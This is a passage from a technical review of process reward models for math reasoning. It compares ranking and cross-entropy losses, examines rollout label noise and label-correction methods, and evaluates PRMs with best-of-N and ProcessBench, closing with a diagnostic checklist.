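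This would be a minor problem if false-positive labels were scattered at random, but rollouts tend to locate the error a little too late. The last 1 before the first 0 is therefore among the labels most likely to be wrong, and PQM ranks that step highest. The harm can't be overwhelming, since Li and Li's PQM models were trained on such labels and still usually beat models trained with cross-entropy. A developer could probably reduce it by leaving the last step labelled 1 out of the ranking of correct steps, or by dropping that ranking and keeping only the margin.

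### How flipped labels change the gradients

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, from February 2026, analyses the effect of flips on training itself. It treats the PRM as a logistic regression on $\phi$, the network's internal representation of a step. Let $q$ be the true probability that the step is correct. At the best possible weights, the gradient for one label is $(q-y)\,\phi$, and its average squared length is $q(1-q)\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2$. If each label flips with probability $\eta$, this becomes

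$$\big[(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q)+\eta\big]\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

For a step with $q=0.5$, the bracket is 0.25 for any $\eta$. For a step with $q=0.99$, it rises from 0.01 to 0.11 when a tenth of the labels flip. Flips therefore add the most disturbance to steps whose clean labels would nearly all agree. The paper uses this to explain why performance levels off quickly as the training set grows.

It also treats the first term as useful signal and the second as noise, which is harder to accept. At the best weights, gradients from clean labels average to zero, so their squared length measures random variation rather than progress. The formula therefore doesn't show that steps the PRM is unsure about are more informative, though they may well be.

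The formula uses the same flip rate for every step, so the paper adds a model in which the rate depends on the number of successful rollouts. A positive label counts as unreliable if the step's true success probability is below some cutoff. If all success probabilities are equally likely beforehand and the cutoff is 0.25, a positive label based on one success in 16 rollouts is unreliable with probability 95%. This probability falls to 43% with four successes and 1% with eight. An unreliable label can still be right, though, because a correct step on a hard problem may also have a low success probability.

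The experiments bear out this caveat. They used VisualPRM400K, the dataset with 16 rollouts per step, and measured step F1 on VisualProcessBench.

| Labels, all with cross-entropy | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if at least one rollout succeeds | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| 1 if at least two succeed | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| 1 if at least three succeed | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| Soft labels | 61.5 | 62.2 |

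Changing positive labels with one or two successes to 0 lowered F1 for both models, whereas it should have raised F1 if those labels were mostly wrong. The paper concludes that low counts come from both lucky repairs and correct steps on hard problems. Hard labels also beat soft ones here with the same loss for both, unlike in the experiments by Luo and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Part of that gap may again come from the different cutoffs the two kinds of label imply.

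Selecting data worked better than relabelling it. The paper scores each solution by multiplying two quantities, how evenly it mixes steps labelled correct and incorrect, and the average success rate of the steps labelled correct. For InternVL2.5-8B, training on the highest-scoring tenth of the data gave an F1 of 65.5, slightly above the result for the full dataset, while training on a random tenth gave 62.9.

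The mix of correct and incorrect steps seems to matter more than the reliability of the labels. Training on a quarter of the data chosen by mix alone gave 64.7, while a quarter chosen by reliability alone gave 62.8, below the 63.4 from a random quarter. The quarter with the lowest success rates, which should contain the noisiest positive labels, still reached 64.2. Incorrect steps make up 12.6% of that quarter but only 3.6% of the full dataset, so the additional examples of errors apparently compensated for the noise.

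### Experiments with known flips

A direct test would flip a known share of clean step labels, then train one PRM with cross-entropy and another with a ranking loss. No such experiment appears to have been published. *The Hidden Bias* is the closest PRM study. Its simulation trained two identical networks on the same pairs, and the pairwise network ordered pairs more accurately when its two scores were close. But the simulation flipped no labels, and a pair that gets close scores from one network may not get close scores from the other.

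*Unsupervised Pairwise Learning Optimization Framework for Cross-Corpus EEG-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) compared pairwise and pointwise training on recognising emotions from brain recordings. With 40% label noise, accuracy fell from 58.9% to 54.2% with pairwise training and from 53.7% to 44.6% with pointwise training. This supports the claim that ranking losses tolerate label noise better, but brain recordings have no shared prefixes, and the label errors were unlike those that occur when a rollout repairs a wrong step.

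With a ranking loss, label noise can shrink the gaps between scores while barely reducing accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained ordinary reward models, which score whole responses, with a Bradley–Terry loss on human preferences, after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a known share of pairs. Swapping 10% of pairs reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the two scores shrank much faster, falling to half its original size at 16% swaps for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The flip formula predicts this pattern, since swaps narrow the gap but preserve the order of the scores.

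Results also depended heavily on which pairs were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps removed nearly all of what the model had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Sampling error in rollouts also reverses close pairs most often, so requiring a minimum gap between success rates is a sensible precaution.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar contrast with graded preferences. Noise that shifted the labels systematically barely affected its reward model, but the model got steadily worse as random labels replaced more of the real ones. Both studies show that ranking tolerates some noise, but neither included a pointwise loss, so they don't show whether ranking tolerates more noise than cross-entropy does.

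### Repairing the labels instead

A developer can also keep cross-entropy and correct the labels. Xie and colleagues did this in January 2026 using the two stages described earlier. Discounting rollouts that had repaired the step raised average ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. Three rounds of label revision, which they call Noise-aware Iterative Training, then raised it to 57.4.

The printed F1 scores don't quite match the accuracies beside them. Recalculating F1 from those accuracies gives 31.1, 47.0 and 57.7, so the gains remain. They are far larger than any gain from changing the loss on this benchmark in the comparisons so far.

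Almost all of the improvement was in finding errors. On the MATH part, accuracy on solutions with an error rose from 21.5% to 41.9% and then to 55.2%, while accuracy on error-free solutions stayed between 78% and 80%. PRISM, by contrast, found more errors but also rejected more correct solutions. A higher threshold can't produce the pattern Xie and colleagues report, so their PRM did get better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones.

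In one of their examples, a solution claims that 481 is prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on the original labels scored this step 0.89. The score was 0.43 after the correction and 0.36 after the revisions.

The correction changed the overall quality of the labels only slightly. For the model whose rollouts supplied the training data, agreement with the human labels of PRM800K rose from 66.5% to 69.3%. This gain of about 3 points accompanied a gain of about 14 points in F1, probably because the correction targets repaired errors, which train the PRM to accept exactly the steps it should flag.

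The revision rounds carry more risk. The PRM's score replaces a label when the two differ by more than a threshold, which falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over the three rounds. Suppose the PRM can't distinguish between the incorrect steps in a group, a quarter of which have false-positive labels, and scores them all 0.25. In the first round, the false labels change from 1 to 0.25, while the correct labels of 0 stay because they are within 0.3 of the score. The average label drops from 0.25 to about 0.06, a clear improvement.

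If three quarters of the labels are false, the same rule makes the labels less accurate. The PRM scores the steps 0.75, so the rule changes the correct labels from 0 to 0.75, which raises the average label to 0.94. Revision strengthens the majority label among similar steps, so it should come after a correction that removes the systematic errors, as it does in this method.

The repairs helped less in best-of-8. With solutions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7% and then to 75.9%. The PRM with the original labels did worse than taking a single solution without sampling (72.7%), and the final PRM only matched majority voting (75.8%).

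*SCAN* corrects the labels without a judge. Ding and colleagues divide each soft label by the model's self-confidence on the problem and cap the result at 1:

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\hat p_t}{\text{self-confidence}},\;1\right)$$

This applies to the first step labelled 0 and the two steps before it, where false-positive labels are most common. Earlier steps keep their hard label of 1.

Suppose the model solves the pens and notebooks problem in 60% of attempts. Step 5 is the first step labeled 0, so steps 3 to 5 get new labels. Step 3 gets 1 because its soft label, 0.875, is above 0.6. Step 4's false 1 becomes 0.125/0.6 = 0.21, which shrinks its cross-entropy gradient from −0.88 to −0.09. Steps 1 and 2 keep their 1, although their soft labels are only 0.625 and 0.75.

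Dividing by self-confidence removes the difficulty that all steps of a problem share, so it gives a pointwise loss much of the benefit that a ranking loss gets from comparing steps. The division works poorly when self-confidence is low. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, a wrong step with a success rate of 0.2 would get a label of 0.8. Ding and colleagues avoid most of these cases by annotating only problems with high self-confidence.

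Trained on about 197,000 solutions, the resulting PRM reached an average ProcessBench F1 of 59.1. Ding and colleagues report a gain of 39.2 points over the base model prompted as a judge, which scored 19.9. A fairer baseline is a PRM from the same model family trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s uncorrected labels, which scored 28.9, though its solutions were also different. Ding and colleagues also report, in plots, that the tolerance around the first 0 and the division both improved results on the same data.

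The new PRM also beat one trained on the human labels of PRM800K, which scored 56.5, but only on the easier parts of the benchmark. On the OlympiadBench part, it recognised 47.8% of the error-free solutions, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels. The new PRM's training set used only MATH problems and left out those that were hard for the completing model, so it had few examples of correct steps that rarely lead to a right answer.

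## Testing the trained classifier: step accuracy and best-of-N

A fair comparison of two losses uses the same base model and the same labeled solutions, and changes only the loss. Two studies come close to this. Li and Li trained PRMs with cross-entropy, squared error and PQM's ranking loss on the hard labels of *Math-Shepherd*. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* proposes a PRM that also reads each solution backwards, but its baselines are ordinary left-to-right PRMs trained with the same three losses on the same labels. It also reused the solutions that Li and Li had sampled for best-of-N, yet the two studies disagree about which loss is best.

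### PQM's own results

Li and Li started each PRM from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They tested on MATH500 and on GSM-Plus, 2,400 questions that measure how robustly models solve grade-school problems. Three generators supplied 128 solutions to each problem, and every PRM ranked the solutions by their lowest step score. The table averages the results for N = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. The "one sample" column shows the generator's accuracy without selection.

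| Test set and generator | One sample | Squared error | Cross-entropy | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4 | 36.8 | 38.5 | 38.9 | 40.8 |
| MATH500, MuggleMath-13B | 18.4 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.8 |
| MATH500, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 49.4 | 47.8 |
| GSM-Plus, MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.0 | 58.5 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| GSM-Plus, MuggleMath-13B | 43.2 | 58.2 | 60.5 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
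| GSM-Plus, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 67.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 72.8 |

With a margin (ζ) of 4, PQM beat cross-entropy in 29 of the 30 combinations of generator, test set and N. Li and Li emphasise a gain much larger than the typical one. On MATH500 with Llama-3-70B, accuracy at N = 128 rose from 39.8% with cross-entropy to 51.4% with PQM. At N = 8 it rose from 43.6% to 47.6%. Of the five values of N, 128 is where cross-entropy did worst and PQM did best. The 51.4% also comes from the better of the two margins, and with ζ = 4 the figure is 47.8%. The average gain with ζ = 4 is more representative. It is 6.1 points for Llama-3-70B on MATH500 and between 1.2 and 3.2 points for the other five combinations of generator and test set.

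The cross-entropy PRM was also unusually weak on Llama's solutions. At N = 128 it was only 2.4 points better than taking one sample, and an outcome model trained by Li and Li beat it on average, with 44.0%. Its accuracy fell as N grew, which can happen when a few wrong solutions get extremely high scores. Suppose 1% of a generator's samples are wrong but score above every right solution. Best-of-N then picks a wrong solution whenever the batch contains one of these samples, which happens $1 - 0.99^8 \approx 8\%$ of the time for N = 8 and $1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 72\%$ of the time for N = 128.

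Two PRMs choose from the same solutions, so the difference in their accuracy depends only on problems where exactly one of them picks a right answer. If these are a share $d$ of $n$ problems, the standard error of a small difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d = 0.2$, that is 2.0 points on MATH500 and 0.9 on GSM-Plus. By this measure, the GSM-Plus gains of about 3 points are unlikely to be chance, but the 2-point gains on MATH500 could be.

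Retraining adds variation that this formula leaves out. For their ablations, Li and Li retrained PQM on 390,000 solutions instead of 440,000. Individual MATH500 results changed by up to 4.4 points, but averages over the five values of N changed by at most 1.7, so the averages are safer to compare.

The choice of base model affected accuracy more than the loss did. With PQM at ζ = 4, average accuracy on MATH500 ranged from 34.5% to 43.6% across six base models, while replacing cross-entropy with PQM on the DeepSeek model raised it from 38.0% to 41.5%. An instruction-tuned Qwen2 mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 43.5%, compared with 36.6% for a 13-billion-parameter MetaMath model. An experiment that changes both the loss and the base model therefore provides very little evidence about the effect of the loss.

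### Beam search and smaller datasets

Li and Li also used the PRMs to guide a beam search on MATH500 with a beam of 8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 26.4% with the cross-entropy PRM and 31.6% with PQM, while Eurus-7B scored 24.2% and 29.2%. In an ablation with Eurus, ten versions of PQM with different margins and loss formulas all scored between 24.8% and 28.8%, so PQM's advantage seems real but is probably a little less than 5 points.

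The Llama result has an odd baseline. Li and Li report 17.2% on MATH500 for that model without search, whereas *The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports 44.6%. A poor prompt or a strict answer parser could explain the low figure. If so, some of the gain from search may have come from finding well-formatted answers.

The results of the data-size experiment are stranger. The table shows best-of-N accuracy on MATH500, averaged over the three generators and five values of N, with ζ = 4 for PQM. Taking one sample would give an accuracy of 26.7%.

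| Share of *Math-Shepherd* used | Cross-entropy | PQM |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.1 | 24.4 |
| 50% | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| 75% | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| 100% | 38.0 | 41.5 |

With half the data or less, PRMs trained with either loss selected solutions worse than chance. Li and Li conclude that PQM is more sample-efficient. The third row supports this, since PQM with 75% of the data beat cross-entropy with all of it. The first two rows can't support any claim about the losses, because neither PRM had learned to select solutions.

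A jump of 10 to 15 points between 50% and 75% of the dataset suggests that training stopped too early. In the ablations, each update used 2,048 solutions and the loss took about 200 updates to level off. At that batch size, one pass over half the dataset takes only 107 updates. A better experiment would give every PRM the same number of updates, repeating the smaller datasets as needed.

The same problem may have affected another baseline. Li and Li trained one PRM with squared error on continuous labels from tree search, and it averaged only 29.9% on MATH500. The PRM that guided the search had been trained on half of *Math-Shepherd*, so its guidance may have been close to useless. The result is therefore weak evidence against squared error or continuous labels.

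### A second test of the same three losses

The baselines in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* cover three base models, three generators and two test sets, which gives 18 settings. Every PRM again used the minimum rule, and PQM used a margin of 4. Averaged over N, the ranking loss beat cross-entropy in 17 of the 18 settings.

That count overstates the evidence for ranking, because six of the settings use Rho-Math-1B, the smallest base model. In five of those six, all three of its PRMs did worse than taking one sample, judging by the single-sample accuracies in Li and Li. On GSM-Plus with MetaMath-Mistral-7B, for example, ranking beat cross-entropy 42.1% to 36.6%, but choosing a solution at random would have given 48.0%. Ranking won all 12 settings with the two larger base models, by an average of 2.7 points with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 1.6 with DeepSeek-Math-7B. Its smallest lead on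 MATH500 with the DeepSeek model was 40.56% to 40.24%, on Llama-3-70B's solutions.

Squared error reached 42.52% in that last comparison, and it was the best of the three losses in five of the six DeepSeek settings. Li and Li had found it the worst. Both studies used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek mathematics model, so their MATH500 averages are easy to put side by side:

| Loss | Li and Li | *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* |
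|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 38.0 | 32.3 |
| PQM, ζ = 4 | 41.5 | 33.8 |

Squared error did equally well in both studies, while the other two losses did much worse in the second. The most likely cause is the difference in training settings. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* used a learning rate of 0.00003 and 64 solutions per update, while the ablations in Li and Li used 0.000002 and 2,048. A higher learning rate and smaller batches make training noisier. Squared error may tolerate the noise better because a sigmoid output limits its gradient on labels that strongly contradict the score, but neither study tested this.

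Using one learning rate for every loss can favour one of them. The comparison is fairer if each loss gets the same tuning budget, with tuning done on solutions that are not in the final test.

All the baselines were also single runs. An ablation averaged the scores of two cross-entropy PRMs trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with different random seeds, which gives some idea of how much a second run can matter. Accuracy rose by 4.5 points in one setting and fell by 3.1 in another. Averaging two equally good PRMs would normally help a little, so the second run was probably much worse on some test sets. Ranking's lead over cross-entropy with this base model was 0.8 to 5.1 points.

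### Step accuracy gives a different order

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* also tested its Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B baselines on ProcessBench, where cross-entropy did best:

| ProcessBench part, F1 | Cross-entropy | Squared error | PQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.8 | 50.7 | 43.0 |
| MATH | 37.7 | 21.1 | 28.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.3 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.0 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Average | 28.7 | 21.3 | 23.8 |

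The threshold may explain much of this. An F1 of 5.4 means that one of the two underlying accuracies was at most 5.4%, so the squared-error PRM either missed nearly every error on Omni-MATH or rejected nearly every sound solution. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on *Math-Shepherd* with cross-entropy scored similarly, with an F1 of 62.5 on GSM8K and 7.7 on Omni-MATH. It accepted 95.0% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors. The squared-error PRM probably also accepted too many wrong steps, and a higher threshold might have helped it considerably.

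A fixed threshold is also a problem for PQM because PQM's margin lowers the scores of uncertain steps. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* gives no threshold for any of the three losses. If it used 0.5 for all of them, the comparison was unfair to PQM.

Two studies from 2026 that did tune thresholds found the opposite order. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trained PRMs on *Math-Shepherd*, some with PQM and others directly on the hard labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) relabeled 80,000 *Math-Shepherd* solutions with eight new rollouts per step and compared all three losses. The best-of-N results in the table are for MATH500. The pointwise loss is cross-entropy, though only presumably in the second row.

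| Study and base model | ProcessBench F1, pointwise | ProcessBench F1, PQM | Best-of-N, pointwise | Best-of-N, PQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 23.8 | 33.4 | 37.1 |
| *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 27.8 | 38.1 | 53.8 | 52.0 |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.7 | 37.9 | 45.4 | 44.0 |

Ranking scored about 10 F1 points higher than cross-entropy in both newer studies, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the loss. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* tuned the threshold only for PQM. Lee and colleagues tuned it for every PRM, but on the test data. Their cross-entropy PRM also apparently learned from soft labels, while PQM must have used a hard version of those labels, because it needs steps divided into correct and incorrect. Still, PQM did worse than cross-entropy where no threshold adjustment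 is known and much better where the threshold was adjusted. We would expect this if PQM separates correct from incorrect steps well but its scores are too high or too low for the unadjusted threshold.

The results where ranking did slightly worse at best-of-N are less informative. The 1.4-point gap in Lee and colleagues amounts to seven problems. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, PQM was about 3.5 points behind on solutions from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B but 1.5 points ahead on those from Qwen2.5-7B. The two PRMs in that comparison also aggregated step scores differently, one by the minimum and the other by the product. Lee and colleagues used the average step score to choose among solutions. Both studies in which ranking did better at best-of-N used the minimum for every training loss.

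Ranking's lead in F1 nearly disappeared when Lee and colleagues switched to their own labels, which measure how much a step raises the probability that a language model assigns to the right answer, compared with several wrong ones. Training on these labels raised F1 with cross-entropy from 27.7 to 34.6. Squared error reached 35.5 and PQM's ranking loss reached 35.6.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* did better still without any step labels. Its loss takes a weighted average of the error probabilities of all prefixes in a solution, giving more weight to the higher ones, and applies cross-entropy to that average and the outcome label. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, the method reached an F1 of 40.2 and a best-of-N accuracy of 55.2%. One setting was tuned on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which may have raised the F1 slightly.

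### Choosing a threshold for each loss

The simplest fair procedure is to choose a separate threshold for each PRM on the same labelled solutions, then keep it fixed for the test. The rule for spotting an error can also vary. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) considered flagging a step if its score was more than a set amount below the previous step's. For each PRM, it picked the rule and threshold with the best F1 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench.

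A rule based on how far the logit falls from one step to the next suits PQM, whose loss controls the gaps between steps better than their level. No single threshold on the logit itself works for the five solutions to $x=\sqrt{11-2x}+4$ whose logits Li and Li print. But the largest fall in the correct solution is 0.96, and the smallest fall at a first error is 1.16, so flagging any fall greater than 1.1 would locate the error in all four wrong solutions and accept the right one. The same rule would reject a correct solution to another problem, about perfect cubes, because the logit falls by 1.27 at the last step.

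The area under the ROC curve (AUC) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It can't replace ProcessBench, since it doesn't test whether the PRM finds the *first* error. Lee and colleagues trained PRMs on two kinds of rollout label. On the MATH part, the PRMs had almost identical AUCs, 0.759 and 0.757, but their F1 scores were 38.8 and 43.8. ProcessBench requires a PRM to accept every step before the error, so one low score on an early step makes the whole solution count as wrong, but it barely changes the AUC, which is computed over thousands of steps.

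### Why best-of-N can reward a poor judge of steps

Zhang and colleagues trained four PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with different labels. Best-of-8 averages seven benchmarks.

| Labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, the Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, the Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
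| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |

The first three rows are in opposite orders on the two measures. The best-of-8 differences are small, and the last row shows that worse step judgment does not always come with better selection. But someone who looked only at best-of-8 would have preferred the rollout labels to the human ones, although the human-labelled PRM was 16 points better at finding errors.

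Zhang and colleagues blame solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which best-of-N counts as successes. Suppose that on a hard problem 15% of samples are sound, 15% are flawed but have the right answer, and 70% have a wrong answer. A perfect judge of steps picks a sound solution whenever there is one. Otherwise it sees only flawed solutions, and if it scores them all equally, it picks one at random. For N = 8 its accuracy is

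$$1-0.85^8+0.85^8\times\frac{0.15}{0.85}=0.78$$

If each of eight sampled answers is independently wrong with probability 0.7, a perfect judge of final answers fails only when all eight are wrong. Its best-of-8 accuracy is therefore $1-0.7^8=0.94$, even though it checks none of the steps.

ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning. These are a good test of whether a PRM judges reasoning, because it can't succeed by recognising wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on these solutions separately. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* located the error in 3.8% of them, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark. The one trained on PRM800K located 38.2%, and the team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered labels, located 53.9%.

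Zhang and colleagues also checked which step each PRM scored lowest. For four public PRMs, including the original one from *Math-Shepherd*, it was the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They see this as a sign that developers who optimise for best-of-N end up with outcome models. That may be true, but rollout labels alone can produce the same pattern, because the chance of success is exactly zero after a wrong final answer but usually above zero after an earlier mistake.

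### Matching the aggregation rule to the labels

The minimum and product rules suit PRMs trained on correctness, because one very low score should be enough to reject a solution. They suit rollout-trained PRMs less well, because a low score on an early step no longer matters once the solution is finished, and the last score is the best estimate of whether the answer is right.

The pens and notebooks problem shows how the wrong rule can change which solution is chosen. The wrong solution is the running example, which adds 42 instead of subtracting it. The right one uses trial and error, starting with 7 notebooks and 7 pens, which cost 56 dollars. Swapping one notebook for a pen saves 2 dollars and gives the answer, 6 notebooks. The scores below are invented.

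| PRM trained on | Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Right | 0.40, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Rollouts | Wrong | 0.62, 0.75, 0.87, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Correctness | Right | 0.85, 0.90, 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Correctness | Wrong | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

With the rollout-trained PRM, the minimum rule picks the wrong solution. The right solution starts with a guess, and the generator rarely solves problems that it starts this way, so the first step gets a low score even though the later steps show that the solution is correct. The last-step rule picks the right solution.

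The last-step rule makes the mistake with the correctness-trained PRM. If the PRM's labels stopped at the first error, it never learned to score later steps, and "Ana bought 48 notebooks" does follow from the line before. The minimum and product rules both take the 0.10 score at step 4 into account.

The product happens to work in both cases here, despite its bias against long solutions.

The measured differences are mostly small. These are averages from Zhang and colleagues for best-of-8 on solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct:

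| PRM | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, *Math-Shepherd* rollouts | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Original *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 7B, human labels | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen 7B, filtered labels | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The last-step rule scored about 1 point higher than the product with the first PRM, but it didn't help the original *Math-Shepherd* PRM, which also learned from rollouts. The first PRM's gain also disappeared on solutions from a 72-billion-parameter generator. The theory gives a sensible default, but developers should still test the alternatives.

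Results on a single benchmark can vary much more. On MMLU STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, one public PRM based on *Math-Shepherd*'s method chose the right answer from the larger generator's solutions 67.1% of the time with the last-step rule and 83.4% with the product. This 16.3-point gap is larger than almost any reported difference between losses.

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* compared four rules for combining the step scores of its two-way PRM. Averaged over all settings, the mean gave 47.5%, the minimum 47.3%, the product 47.0% and the maximum 45.9%. The maximum did surprisingly well, given that it ignores every step except the best one. This must be partly because the PRM reads later steps before scoring earlier ones, so a wrong ending can lower every score. The result also suggests that best-of-N depends largely on how the PRM scores the solution overall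 and only weakly on which step is wrong.

### A checklist for a trained PRM

| Test | Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N against one sample and majority voting | Accuracy below one sample | Too little training, or reversed scores |
| Best-of-N at several values of N | Accuracy falls as N grows | A few wrong solutions get the highest scores |
| Minimum, product and last-step rules on the same scores | Large differences between rules | The rule doesn't fit the labels, or solution length affects the choice |
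| ProcessBench accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, reported separately | One is high and the other close to zero | Badly chosen threshold |
| Threshold chosen on separate labelled solutions | The gap between two losses disappears | The losses differ in the level of their scores |
| Solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning | The PRM accepts most of them | It predicts outcomes instead of judging steps |
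| Sound solutions to hard problems | The PRM rejects many of them | It learned the generator's chance of success |
| Two or three training runs per loss | Runs differ as much as the losses do | The comparison can't tell the losses apart |
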